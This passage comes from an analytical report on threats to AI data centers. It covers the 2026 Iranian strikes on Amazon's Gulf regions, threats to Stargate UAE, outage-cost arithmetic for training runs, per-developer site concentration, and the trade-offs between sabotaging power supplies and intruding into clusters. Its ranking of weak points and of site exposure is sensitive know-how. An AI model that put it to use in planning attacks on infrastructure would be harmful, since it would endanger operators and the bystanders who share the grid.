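An on-site plant puts the generators and computers behind the same fence, where the same guards can watch both. Small groups like the arsonists in Berlin would have to enter a protected site instead of burning an unguarded cable miles away. The plant's gas pipeline still runs outside the fence, though pipeline companies bury much of it.

Putting the power plant on site is more dangerous in a war, because a state with missiles, such as Iran, could damage the plant and the computing halls in a single attack. Iran threatened the Stargate campus in the United Arab Emirates in 2026. A campus without a grid connection cannot replace the lost power with output from stations hundreds of miles away, as a utility can.

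An on-site plant also needs transformers and switchgear to collect its generators' output and carry it to the data halls. Holbrook and colleagues warn that generators are useless to a campus that is still waiting for this equipment. Some plants may avoid the largest transformers because they generate at a voltage the campus can distribute directly, but others still need them. A company with hundreds of working engines and full gas pressure could still be unable to run its GPUs until it repaired damaged transformers or switchgear.

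## Iran's strikes on Amazon data centers in 2026

A state with missiles or drones can attack a data center directly, which is the main alternative to attacking its electricity or cooling. Iran did so in March 2026, in the first confirmed military attack on a major cloud provider's data centers. The case is the best available evidence about direct strikes, but Iran was already at war, and it hit cloud sites rather than known AI training clusters.

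### The strikes of March 1

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on February 28, and Iran retaliated with missiles and drones against Gulf states that host American forces. Before dawn on March 1, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), according to The Next Web's *Iran threatens to destroy OpenAI’s $30bn Stargate data centre in Abu Dhabi* (2026). Another drone landed near an Amazon site in Bahrain and damaged it.

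Amazon first said only that "objects" had caused sparks and a fire at one UAE site, leading to a temporary power shutdown, according to w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes*. The Stack reports that the company confirmed the drone strikes nearly 36 hours after it first reported disruption. Customers therefore had to decide whether to move their work before Amazon told them the cause.

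Cloud companies divide each region into availability zones, separate data centers meant to back one another up. Amazon's UAE region has three, and the strikes badly impaired two of them at once. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that this defeated standard recovery plans, which, like N+1 redundancy, depend on failures coming one at a time. Kahn (2026), in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, reported outages in banking and payments, and one large Abu Dhabi bank's mobile app went down.

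Amazon said the strikes caused structural damage, disrupted power delivery and, in some cases, led to water damage from putting out the fires, according to Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026). The company declined to answer questions beyond its status page, so outsiders can't tell how many servers were destroyed and how many only lost power. A direct strike can evidently stop computers by cutting their electricity as well as by wrecking them, which makes it hard to use this case to compare direct strikes with attacks on the power supply.

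### Later attacks and unconfirmed claims

Bahrain suffered more attacks in the following weeks. On April 1, *Iran Hits Bahrain Site Hosting Amazon Web Services* (Kanchwala, 2026) relayed local reports that Iranian missiles had struck a site owned by the telecoms company Batelco that houses Amazon equipment. UNN's *Iran claims strike on Amazon data center in Bahrain* reported that Bahrain's Interior Ministry had confirmed crews were fighting a fire at a company's facility after an Iranian attack. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (Markovic, 2026) reported that a second Bahrain zone failed in April, which took the whole region offline.

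Iran's Revolutionary Guards announced in early April that they had "attacked and destroyed" an Amazon data center in Bahrain (Ynet, *Iran claims strike on Amazon data center in Bahrain, threatens more attacks*). They also said they had hit an Oracle data center in Dubai, but Dubai's media office called that claim false (China Daily, 2026).

A ceasefire agreed in June collapsed in July. On July 21, Iran's Revolutionary Guards said their cruise missiles had destroyed Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain. *Iran's IRGC claims attack on Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (Kamiar, 2026) found no response from Amazon, Bahrain or the United States, and *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* (w.media, 2026) found no confirmation on Amazon's status page. On July 24, the Guards said they had destroyed what was left of the site, according to *伊朗伊斯兰革命卫队声称已摧毁亚马逊在巴林数据中心的残余建筑*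 (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik.

The Guards had by then claimed three times to have destroyed an Amazon data center in Bahrain. They may have meant different buildings, but at least one claim was probably exaggerated. The damage in March is much better established because Amazon described it.

Iran's Revolutionary Guards variously described the strikes as a response to Amazon's support for the US military and as revenge for assassinations and an American air strike. Amazon's military support also bears on whether the data centers were lawful targets. None of Iran's stated reasons concerned AI development, so the attacks show that a state will hit data centers in a war, but not that one would do so to slow a rival's AI work.

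### Amazon's repairs

On April 30, two months after the first strikes, Amazon said that restoring the UAE region would take several months. The company's status page still listed 37 services there as disrupted, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026). Some customers' workloads still ran normally, but Amazon said the region could not reliably support applications. It suspended billing and urged all customers to move out of the region (Tom's Hardware, *Amazon's Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks*).

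On September 15, Amazon said it could not restore data stored only in its Bahrain region or only in one of the three UAE zones. Recovery work continued on the other two. Amazon said it was replacing damaged infrastructure in the UAE and would give an update on services there "in the coming months", but its next update on Bahrain would not come until early 2027. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* notes that the company gave no date for either region's return.

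By then the UAE region had been impaired for six and a half months, while none of the attacks on electricity described earlier left customers without power for more than about four days. Amazon's outage also fits the six months or more that a security lead predicted to Gladstone AI's visitors, though the drones did far more than destroy one component.

Some of the delay probably had little to do with the damage. Iran could attack again at any time, so Amazon had good reason not to install expensive new equipment, and it had less need to hurry once its customers had left. A company repairing a similar building in peacetime might finish sooner.

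More importantly, a direct strike can permanently destroy data, because an explosion, fire or water can ruin the drives. Stored files usually survive a power cut, and they usually survive a cooling failure if the machines shut down in time. An AI developer that kept all its checkpoints at one site could lose an entire training run to a missile.

### How customers recovered

Many customers restored their services long before the damaged data centers could be repaired. The ride-hailing company Careem moved its services to other Amazon regions overnight, according to Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage* (2026). Kong's incident log, *Major outage in Konnect Middle East region* (2026), shows that the software company moved to a backup region and had almost everything working by March 5, though reports on its customers' usage were still hours late.

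Kong's backup region was also in the Middle East. Amazon had advised customers to recover into other regions, "ideally in Europe", according to 404 Media's *Amazon data centers on fire after Iranian missile strikes on Dubai*. The later collapse of the Bahrain region shows why distance mattered. A second site in the same war zone protects well against a fire but much less against a hostile state.

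By September, most customers had resumed work elsewhere from backups or data they could still copy, according to Amazon's statement in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026). Customers without a copy outside the damaged zones could not, and TeleGeography notes that rules requiring some data to stay in the country were another obstacle. When Iran claimed its strike on Bahrain in July, Tom's Hardware's *Amazon data center in Bahrain struck and destroyed by Iranian cruise missiles* reported no effect on Amazon's services, because the company had already moved its customers.

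If operators can move computing elsewhere, destroying a data center causes a few days of disruption rather than a lasting loss, and further strikes on the same site achieve very little. The same should be true of an attack on the data center's power supply.

AI training is harder to move than a bank's app, which needs only a few ordinary servers of the kind Amazon has in many regions. A copied checkpoint is useful only where there are enough spare GPUs. If the computing hardware at New Carlisle were lost, no other campus on Epoch AI's November list would be large enough to take over all of its work, even if that campus had no other work to do. Justin Copie, who runs an Amazon partner company, told Haranas that people don't realize how scarce computing capacity is, including for running AI models.

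A company with several campuses could still move its most important run to another site and delay less urgent work. Its loss would depend on the share of its total capacity at the damaged site. The Gulf strikes do not directly test this, because Tom's Hardware could not establish in *Iran claims it has hit Oracle data center in Dubai* whether any of the sites Iran hit was an AI data center.

### The threat to Stargate UAE

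On April 3, Iran threatened Stargate UAE by name. The AI campus is under construction near Abu Dhabi for OpenAI and its partners, with a planned capacity of one gigawatt and a cost of about $30 billion. In a video, the Iranian military spokesman Ebrahim Zolfaghari promised "complete and utter annihilation" of power plants, energy infrastructure and information technology in Israel, and of similar companies in the region with American shareholders, if the United States carried out its threats against Iranian power plants. The video then showed a satellite image of the campus, according to w.media's *Iran directly threatens Stargate UAE*.

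Iran had threatened energy and information technology targets together before. In March, President Trump gave Iran 48 hours to reopen the Strait of Hormuz and threatened to attack its power plants if it refused. To Vima reported that the Revolutionary Guards replied, "If you hit electricity, we hit electricity." DW reported that Zolfaghari had threatened the region's energy infrastructure, information technology systems and desalination plants.

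On July 21, Iran claimed an attack on a data center in Bahrain that, if the claim is true, followed the same pattern. The Guards described it as a response to an American strike the day before on Darkhovin, an Iranian nuclear power plant under construction.

Iran's threats suggest that a state may treat an attack on a power plant as equivalent to bombing the data center the plant supplies, even if the attacker chose the plant because it seemed less provocative. But Iran is only one government and made these threats during a war, and China or the United States might judge such an attack differently.

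Iran also retaliated against energy targets in the Gulf. After Israel attacked the South Pars gas field in mid-March, Iran damaged a major liquefied natural gas facility in Qatar, according to *The consequences of bombing Iran's power stations*. Gas supplies can therefore become wartime targets too, which is a risk for any data center campus that burns gas for its own power. But Amazon attributed its power problems in March to strikes on and near its own buildings, so its outage is poor evidence of how damage to a Gulf power station would affect a data center.

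The threat to Stargate UAE was believable partly because the site is close to Iran and hard to hide. It lies near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops, and its exact location was not public until Iran's video showed it. Small Wars Journal's *Iran's Stargate Threat* (2026) cites a finding by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, that Iran's target list included 29 technology sites in four countries. It also quotes Dennis Murphy, a Georgia Tech researcher, who calls commercial data centers "large, relatively fragile" and notes that they lack dedicated air defenses.

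Destroying a data center with drones costs more than the price of one drone, because defenders shoot down many for each one that gets through. The UAE had intercepted more than 2,000 drones by May. An analyst quoted by The Next Web therefore understated the cost when asking who would insure a $20 billion facility that a $5,000 drone could destroy. Most of the largest AI campuses are in the United States, far beyond the range of drones launched from Iran or China. A direct strike on one would require long-range missiles or people already in the country, who could attack a substation instead.

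### The UAE's new plans

Stargate UAE is the first phase of a planned five-gigawatt campus. At full capacity, the campus could use as much power as a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026). Officials have been rethinking the project since the strikes. Six unnamed people told Reuters that the first phase would probably go ahead with added protection against air attack, while the rest would become a network of sites across the country (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026). Officials were considering putting some of these sites underground or inside mountains.

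G42, the Emirati company leading the project, said work was progressing as planned. But in September, more than a year after the announcement, OpenAI still had not signed a lease, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed by Tom's Hardware. The war is one plausible reason for the delay, though the report does not establish that it was the cause.

Spreading five gigawatts of data centers over many sites would prevent a single missile or substation failure from stopping all of them. They would still account for a quarter of a country's electricity demand, and moving them apart would not disperse the power stations that supply them. Data centers miles apart could still lose power together if they relied on the same plant or high-voltage lines.

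Putting computing halls underground would protect the chips much better than it would protect their cooling. The heat has to reach the outside air, so at least some of the radiators or cooling towers must stay on the surface, and the electricity has to come in from outside. An enemy who could no longer reach the chips would have more reason to attack the power and cooling supply. The planners seem to have considered this, since one of Reuters' sources said the new design would probably include extra backup power and cooling.

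## How much training an outage costs

An attack on a data center's power or cooling helps a rival only if the developer loses a lot of work. A six-hour outage delays a three-month training run by about a third of one percent, while a company that loses a major site for six months can lose about 15 percent of its computing for the year. Both figures use illustrative inputs, because AI companies don't publish all the data needed to calculate them.

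### Failures that training already tolerates

Large training runs stop several times a day without anyone attacking them, because one faulty chip can halt the whole job, and clusters with more chips fail more often. Meta's report *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on about 16,000 GPUs, or about one every three hours. The run still spent more than 90 percent of its time making progress, because it could restart from a checkpoint each time.

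Newer runs lose less time, even at larger sizes. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a recurring Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs that made progress 95 to 97 percent of the time. The job was interrupted 2.3 times a day for every 1,000 servers, or about nine times a day if each server holds eight GPUs. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) reports a figure of up to 97 percent for a three-month job on 9,600 GPUs.

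At about 100,000 GPUs, restarting the whole job after every failure stops working well. Meta's engineers expect a failure every 18 minutes at that size, and a restart takes up to 10 minutes, so the cluster would do useful work only 44 percent of the time. They therefore train 12 copies of the model side by side. If a chip fails, only its copy restarts while the others continue, which raises the useful share to an estimated 80 percent. Google uses a similar method, and its *Gemini 2.5* (2025) report describes hardware interruptions several times an hour, each of which delays training by tens of seconds instead of 10 minutes or more.

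These methods are less useful after a power cut. A restarting copy fetches the latest state of the model from a healthy one, but if the whole site loses power, there is no healthy copy. The developer has to go back to the last checkpoint in permanent storage. Meta's system writes one every 100 training steps, or about every 33 minutes. Published failure records contain little information about power, since they mostly concern broken parts. Cooling faults caused only two of the nearly 700 interruptions that Salpekar and colleagues classify, and their list has no category for a loss of electricity.

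### How often to save

Saving a checkpoint usually pauses training, so saving too often wastes time, but saving too rarely means repeating more work after a failure. Engineers still choose the best interval between checkpoints with a simple rule that John Young published in 1974. *Leto* (2026), a paper on faster recovery, uses Young's rule to set checkpoint intervals for the systems it compares.

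Let δ be the time a save takes, M the average time between failures and τ the interval between saves. The share of time lost to saving and repeated work is roughly

δ ÷ τ + τ ÷ (2M)

The first term is the time spent saving. The second is the repeated work, because a failure at a random moment falls, on average, halfway between two saves. The total is smallest when the two terms are equal, which gives Young's rule:

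τ ≈ √(2 × δ × M)

If saving a checkpoint takes one minute and failures come every three hours, the best interval between saves is about 19 minutes. Saving and repeated work would each take about 5 percent of the time. If a save paused training for only ten seconds, the best interval would be just under eight minutes and the total loss would be about 4 percent. This is why engineers try to write checkpoints in the background.

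Actual intervals vary. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025) derives the same rule and reports that the training run for Ling-1T, a model with a trillion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), saved every 48 minutes. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) compares the rule with records from a run on 504 GPUs that saved every 2.2 hours in its main stage. Across 23 abnormal stops, the run lost an average of 0.98 hours per stop, close to the 1.1 hours predicted by taking half the interval. Stops that operators made just after a save lost a few minutes, while some unexpected failures lost two to three hours.

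### The cost of one outage

For a power cut that stops the whole cluster, the calculation is

time lost = outage + restart + half the checkpoint interval

Suppose an outage lasts six hours, the restart takes one hour and the developer saves progress every half hour. Including an average of 0.25 hours of unsaved work, the run loses 6 + 1 + 0.25 = 7.25 hours, or 0.34 percent of a 90-day run. Losing 10 percent of the run would take about 30 such outages, or one every three days.

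The table applies the same restart time and checkpoint interval to the outages and repairs described earlier. None of those events is known to have stopped an AI training run.

| Length of outage | Example of that length | Time lost | Share of a 90-day run |
|---|---|---|---|
| A moment | Voltage dip at a hall without a UPS | 1.25 hours | 0.06% |
| 6 hours | Longest outages in Ukraine, 2015 | 7.25 hours | 0.34% |
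| 21.5 hours | Amazon's cooling failure, 2026 | 22.75 hours | 1.1% |
| 4 days | Moore County, 2022 | 97.25 hours | 4.5% |
| 27 days | Repairs at Metcalf, 2013 | 27 days | 30% |
| 6 months | Wait for a large component | 6 months | Twice the length of the run |

In all but the first case, the outage itself accounts for nearly all the lost time. Saving checkpoints more often would therefore do little to protect a developer from sabotage. In the six-hour example, a checkpoint saved at the moment of the power cut would reduce the loss by only 15 minutes.

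The same arithmetic helps explain why an operator might do without a UPS for its GPUs. Batteries that last a few minutes would prevent the whole loss from a brief dip in power, but that loss is only 1.25 hours of training. In a six-hour outage, the batteries would give the developer time to save a checkpoint, but only generators or another grid connection would prevent the rest of the loss.

### Slow restarts and damaged machines

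One hour may be too short for a restart. Meta needs ten minutes when the other machines, the network and the cooling are still running, and part of that time grows with the size of the cluster. Setting up communication among the GPUs took 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs but about 200 seconds with 98,000, even with Meta's own improved software. *FFTrainer* (2025) cites an earlier case in which this step took 1,000 seconds with only 2,048 GPUs. Lee, Chen and colleagues warn in *SPARe* (2026) that restarts can take up most of the total training time on clusters of more than 100,000 GPUs.

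After a complete loss of power, staff also have to bring back the cooling, storage and network before they can restart the job. When a Google hall in the Netherlands overheated, the last service returned more than ten hours after the hall had cooled. If an AI cluster took 12 hours to restart, a six-hour outage would lose 18.25 hours of training, or 0.84 percent of the run, and thirty such outages would lose a quarter of the run. A slow restart makes repeated short outages a more serious threat, but adds little to the time lost in a single outage that lasts for weeks.

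Sudden power loss might also damage hardware, apart from any damage from lost cooling. No operator appears to have published how many GPUs fail to restart afterward. Suppose 1 percent of a 100,000-GPU cluster, or 1,000 chips, failed to restart. A developer running 12 copies of the model, as Meta did, could shut one down if it lacked enough spares, use that copy's machines as replacements and continue at eleven-twelfths of the normal speed. A week at that speed would lose another 14 hours of training, about twice as much as the original outage.

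A chip that keeps running but produces wrong results can be worse than one that has failed completely. Meta traced 37 interruptions of this general kind to seven servers, and its engineers needed between several hours and several days to find the causes. There is no published evidence that power cuts create such faults. If they did, a developer might have to discard work done after the restart as well as before it.

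### Losing a site for six months

An outage costs much more training if an attacker destroys equipment that takes months to replace. Suppose a site holds 30 percent of a company's computing capacity and is out for six months, about as long as Amazon's UAE region had been impaired by mid-September. The company would lose 15 percent of a year's computing, equal to 55 days of work at all its sites combined. That is about 600 times the loss from a six-hour outage at the same site.

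But leading AI companies are growing so quickly that this calculation overstates the setback. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. If a company growing at that rate lost 30 percent of its computing power overnight, it would fall back to its level of about three months earlier. By the end of the six months, it would be only about six weeks behind schedule, because the missing site would be a smaller share of the total.

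This assumes that new capacity keeps arriving on time at other sites. Much of the growth comes from new buildings on existing campuses, so an attack that wrecked a campus's main transformers could stop its expansion too. A nervous government or insurer might also delay construction elsewhere.

Wildeford and Delaney estimated that China was about six months behind the United States in 2025. A loss of this size would narrow that lead but probably not eliminate it. Computing power is only one source of progress, and the developer would still have its staff, methods and existing models.

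### How much computing sits at one site

The 30 percent in the example is realistic for some companies. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates how much computing power five American developers had at the end of 2025, in NVIDIA H100 GPU equivalents. The table compares those totals with Epoch AI's estimates for single sites.

| Developer | Total, end of 2025 | Largest known site | Site's computing | Share of total |
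|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 635,000 | Colossus 2 | 278,000 | 44% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | Prometheus (January 2026) | 410,000 | Up to 41% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | New Carlisle | 470,000 | 39% |
| OpenAI | 1,740,000 | Fairwater Atlanta | 370,000 | Up to 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,580,000 | New Albany | 210,000 | Up to 13% |

"Up to" marks sites that the developer may share with another company or with other parts of its own business. The totals are uncertain. Anthropic's could be from 842,000 to 1.72 million, so New Carlisle's share could be from 27 to 56 percent. The site list covers only about 44 percent of the world's AI computing, so a developer could have a larger site that isn't on it.

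SpaceXAI was the most exposed. Its two Colossus campuses near Memphis held 87 percent of its computing, so a regional problem with the grid or gas supply could have affected nearly all of it. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had a much smaller share of their computing at any one site.

These shares have since changed. Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to rent all of Colossus 1, and Epoch AI estimates that New Carlisle gained about 200,000 H100 equivalents in the first half of the year. Since August 2024, the capacity of the world's largest site has doubled about every seven months, while OpenAI's total capacity has doubled about every six months. If both trends continue, OpenAI need not become more dependent on one site.

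Renting computing makes it harder to tell who an attack would hurt. SpaceX now rents parts of Colossus to Anthropic, Google and Reflection AI, so damage there could slow several competitors at once. Renting also gives a developer more ways to recover. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing from cloud companies such as Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. Those four and Meta owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. A cloud company could offer a tenant chips at another site, though it would usually have to take them from other customers or its own projects.

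Less information is available about China. Alibaba's campus at Zhangbei had about 130,000 H100 equivalents in January 2026, a little over a quarter of what New Carlisle had then. An American attack on a site of that size would remove less computing capacity than an attack on New Carlisle, but it could still remove a large share of a Chinese developer's total.

### Training across several sites

Google trained its largest *Gemini* (2023) model across multiple data centers, and other companies have followed. Li, Golden and colleagues (2026) report in *ScaleAcross Explorer* that Meta trained Llama 3 in one building and Llama 4 on more than 100,000 GPUs in several buildings. They expect to need sites in different regions next, because no single location can get enough power. Microsoft has linked its Fairwater campuses in Wisconsin and Atlanta, and describes them in *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*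 as parts of a network that supports a single job.

The usual way to train one model across several sites is to give each site part of every batch of training data. Each site computes an update to the model, and the sites combine their updates before the next step. Distance makes this harder because connections between regions are slower and carry less data than those within a campus. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* mentions an NVIDIA test with a 340-billion-parameter model and two data centers 1,000 km apart.

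An outage at one site can stop a training run spread over several, even if the sites have separate power supplies. With the usual method, each site waits for the others at every step, so an attacker who cut power to one of four sites could stop all four, at least until engineers removed that site from the job.

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes a Google DeepMind method that lets training continue when some of the chips lose power. Separate groups of chips train their own copies of the model and regularly send updates to a central program, which merges whatever arrives without waiting for a group that has dropped out. With four equal groups at four sites, the run would lose about an hour and a half of progress during a six-hour outage at one site.

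In a simulation of 1.2 million chips that each failed once a year on average, dividing the chips into eight groups kept 88 percent of the computing productive, compared with 58 percent for a more conventional method. The resulting models scored about as well on tests. Google DeepMind (2026) has also trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over ordinary network links. These results are promising, but they do not establish that a frontier run could continue after losing a campus, because the models were much smaller than Ling-1T and the simulated failures were of chips rather than whole sites.

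A developer could instead move an interrupted run to another site. Copying a 12-terabyte checkpoint over a link of 5 gigabits per second, the top of the range that DeepMind used, would take more than five hours, so moving would hardly be quicker than waiting out a six-hour outage. In an outage of weeks, the copying time would be trivial, and moving would depend on whether the other site had enough GPUs. OpenAI trains frontier models both at Abilene and on Microsoft's Fairwater machines, so it may have a suitable alternative site.

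### Long runs, experiments and users

An hour's outage matters more for some kinds of AI work than for others. It affects a single long training run most directly, because the run's steps have to happen in order. If the next model depends on that run, a week's outage delays the model by a week unless the developer can move the run or speed it up later.

Extra chips can make up some of the time lost to an outage. In one Decoupled DiLoCo experiment with a small model, doubling the number of groups of chips for part of the run cut the total training time by a quarter. The same extra chips did not speed up the conventional method. A developer that could do this at full scale might borrow computing from other projects and still finish close to schedule.

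Research experiments are easier to rearrange than a frontier training run. Most are much smaller and do not depend on one another, so a company can move them to whichever site has room. If it has to cancel some, it can start with the least promising. Losing 30 percent of its computing capacity might slow its research by less than 30 percent, though a long shortage would force it to give up experiments it valued.

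Serving users is the work that can least be delayed, because users who want an answer now may go to a competitor. Thomas estimates annual revenue at $10 to $12 billion per gigawatt. At that rate, a six-hour outage at a one-gigawatt site would cost about $7 to $8 million, and a six-month outage would cost $5 to $6 billion.

A company that lost a site might protect its revenue by moving customers onto chips set aside for research. Epoch AI estimates that about half of OpenAI's spending on computing in 2025 went to research and development, so it had a large reserve to draw on. An attack on a site that only serves customers could therefore slow the development of new models. If the company protected its research instead, customers would get slower service and the attack might hardly delay its next model.

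## Supply attacks compared with breaking into the cluster

A state could also slow a rival's AI work by breaking into the developer's computing systems. AI companies publish little about how well they could resist this, so most of the evidence comes from researchers' interviews with security experts, including some who work at the companies.

### RAND's security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) introduced the usual scale for AI company security after interviews with 32 experts. The scale has five security levels (SL1 to SL5), each describing the attackers a system could probably stop. The upper levels also require several independent layers of protection, so that one failure doesn't let an intruder through.

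| Level | Attackers it should stop | Independent layers |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Not specified |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Not specified |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees | 2 |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers, who can mount over 100 a year | 4 |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states, which mount only a handful | 8 |

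The scale measures protection against the theft of model weights, and RAND deliberately left sabotage out. Many defenses work against both thieves and saboteurs, but some work only against theft. For example, weights take up terabytes, so a company can make them harder to steal by limiting how much data leaves the building. That limit would not stop a saboteur, who doesn't need to take anything out.

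In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet possible and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. The experts largely agreed about the two lowest levels but not about the two highest, so the scale is least certain for the attackers that matter most here. Some thought SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

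### How well protected the companies are

A nonprofit task force that includes security engineers from frontier AI companies is trying to make SL5 achievable by 2028 or 2029. In the task force's first draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) describe the attacker they have in mind as the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. The target date implies that the companies had not reached SL5 by March 2026.

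Outside assessments agree. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, for which the think tank IAPS consulted 21 experts, finds that AI data centers are "not on track to be secure against advanced nation-state threats". *AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues that private firms can't reach SL5 alone, because each extra layer of protection costs them much more while much of the benefit goes to the rest of society. Nevo, who also worked on the RAND scale, calls for a national effort led by the government in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*.

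Companies' own statements are harder to interpret. In November 2026 Anthropic said it had fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). The figure suggests a serious effort, but outsiders can't tell from it how bad the issues were, how many remain or whether a state could still break in.

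Known breaches show that strong security can fail. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It also lists Google, Microsoft and several US intelligence agencies among the organizations that suffered severe breaches despite spending heavily on security. OpenAI had a significant breach in 2023, according to IAPS.

There is no public case of a state stopping a frontier training run from inside the cluster. The nearest parallel is from the war in Ukraine. According to the American Security Project, hackers linked to Ukraine's security service claimed in 2024 to have virtually destroyed a data center used by Russian military, energy and telecoms organizations. The hackers had reason to exaggerate, but if their claim is accurate, intruders can wreck a data center without touching its power supply.

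A leading state could therefore probably get into a frontier AI company's network if it made this a top priority. The evidence for that is fairly good, though most of it is expert opinion. There is much less evidence about whether the intruders could then disrupt a training run before anyone noticed.

### How tighter security could increase dependence on the supply

Some of the measures that protect a cluster from intruders could make it harder to recover from a power failure. Under RAND's SL5, security comes far ahead of keeping systems running. Staff could not connect an outside device to the isolated network even to investigate a critical fault. Under the draft standard, only specially vetted people could enter the most sensitive areas without an escort, and at least two of them would always have to be present. These rules would probably slow a restart, especially if the site needed outside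 technicians.

The draft standard would also keep the computers that handle the most sensitive models in isolated enclaves, each within a single facility. Staff would have to move large amounts of data between enclaves on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this might make it impossible to train one model across distant sites. A developer that followed the rule could therefore lose one of its best protections against a local power failure.

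The SL5 security rules include availability, meaning that systems keep working when needed, among their aims. But they do not yet settle how to separate the power, cooling and fire suppression that several secure areas share. The rules on power conditioning are meant to stop spies from learning secrets through the power line, and do nothing to keep the electricity on. If companies adopt SL5 without also protecting their electricity and cooling supply, a rival that can no longer get into the cluster will have more reason to attack that supply.

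### Six points of comparison

The table compares the two routes for a state that wants to delay an AI developer. The last column rates the strength of the evidence rather than the danger of each route.

| Point | Electricity and cooling | Computing systems | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Much of the equipment is outside the fence | A leading state can probably get in | Strong for the supply, moderate for the cluster |
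| Knowledge needed | Little for crude damage, much more for a cyberattack | Detailed knowledge of the company's network and training software | Moderate for the supply, weak for the cluster |
| Length of effect | Usually hours or days; months if large equipment has no spare | Hours to weeks; a rival keeps whatever it steals | Strong for short outages, weak for the rest |
| Visibility | Obvious at once, though the cause may not be | May stay hidden for months | Strong for the supply, moderate for the cluster |
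| Harm to bystanders | Often tens of thousands of people on a shared grid | Mainly the company and its customers | Strong for the supply, moderate for the cluster |
| Risk of retaliation | Probably higher, especially on a shared grid | Probably lower if the intrusion stays secret | Weak for both |

### Access and knowledge

The attacks in Moore County and Berlin are strong evidence that small groups can reach power equipment, but weaker evidence that they could do so at a large AI campus, whose few substations are easier to guard.

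Hacking a utility takes more preparation than arson, as the 2015 and 2016 cyberattacks on Ukraine's power grid showed. A state could easily enter a utility's network and still not know how to cause more than a short outage.

A saboteur inside an AI company would need to know how its training software works and what its engineers monitor. That knowledge may be easier to steal than the model weights. According to a later RAND report, a company's techniques and design know-how are spread across code, documents, messages and employees' memories, which makes them much harder to contain. A state that has spied on a company for years may therefore already have much of the knowledge it needs.

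The two routes also overlap. IAPS warns that attackers could tamper with cables, cooling or power systems before installation, then use them to break into the cluster. Even at SL3, RAND wants companies to secure their whole supply chain, including air conditioners.

### Ease and effect

An easy attack may delay the developer very little. A six-hour outage delays a training run by about 7.25 hours. Only the loss of large equipment with no spare is likely to cause a delay of months.

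Tampering with a training run could destroy more work than an outage. If a saboteur corrupts a run and the engineers find out 30 days later, they lose 30 days of work, about 100 times as much as in the six-hour outage, and more if they have no clean checkpoint from before the tampering. But they may find out sooner. When faulty chips produced wrong results at Meta, engineers found the cause within hours or days, although in that case nobody was trying to deceive them.

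A simple formula separates ease from effect:

expected delay = chance of success × delay if the attack succeeds

| Attack | Chance of success | Delay if it succeeds | Expected delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short interruption of the supply | 90% | 2 days | 1.8 days |
| Corrupting a training run | 10% | 30 days | 3 days |
| Destroying a large transformer with no spare | 2% | 180 days | 3.6 days |

The probabilities are assumptions, since nobody has published reliable estimates. With these figures, the easiest attack would achieve the least. The ranking also depends heavily on the defender's preparations. If the site had a compatible spare transformer that staff could install in two weeks, the expected delay from losing a transformer would fall from 3.6 days to less than seven hours.

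Breaking into the cluster also lets a state that is behind in the race copy the developer's weights and methods, which would speed up its own work as well as slow its rival's. A power cut would only slow the rival. A state that already has spies in a company might avoid sabotage because an investigation could expose them and end its access to this information.

### Visibility and attribution

When a large data center loses power, its operator and the grid company know within seconds. They may take much longer to work out what caused the outage and who was responsible, as the Polish attacks and Volt Typhoon showed. Physical sabotage can be just as hard to trace if a state pays local criminals to carry it out.

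An intrusion into a cluster may have no visible effect at first. RAND reports that most of the advanced hacking groups it considers go undetected for years. National security experts told its researchers that the public never hears about the vast majority of attacks by the best-equipped states. Public cases therefore probably understate how often states get into well-defended networks.

Even when a company discovers an intruder, the government may not hear about it. OpenAI did not notify the authorities of its 2023 breach because it judged that the attacker was acting alone, with no link to a foreign government. It may have been right, but a private company has much less intelligence to base that judgment on than a government does. IAPS notes that most AI companies have no duty to report such incidents and recommends requiring or encouraging them to do so.

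### Bystanders and the law of armed conflict

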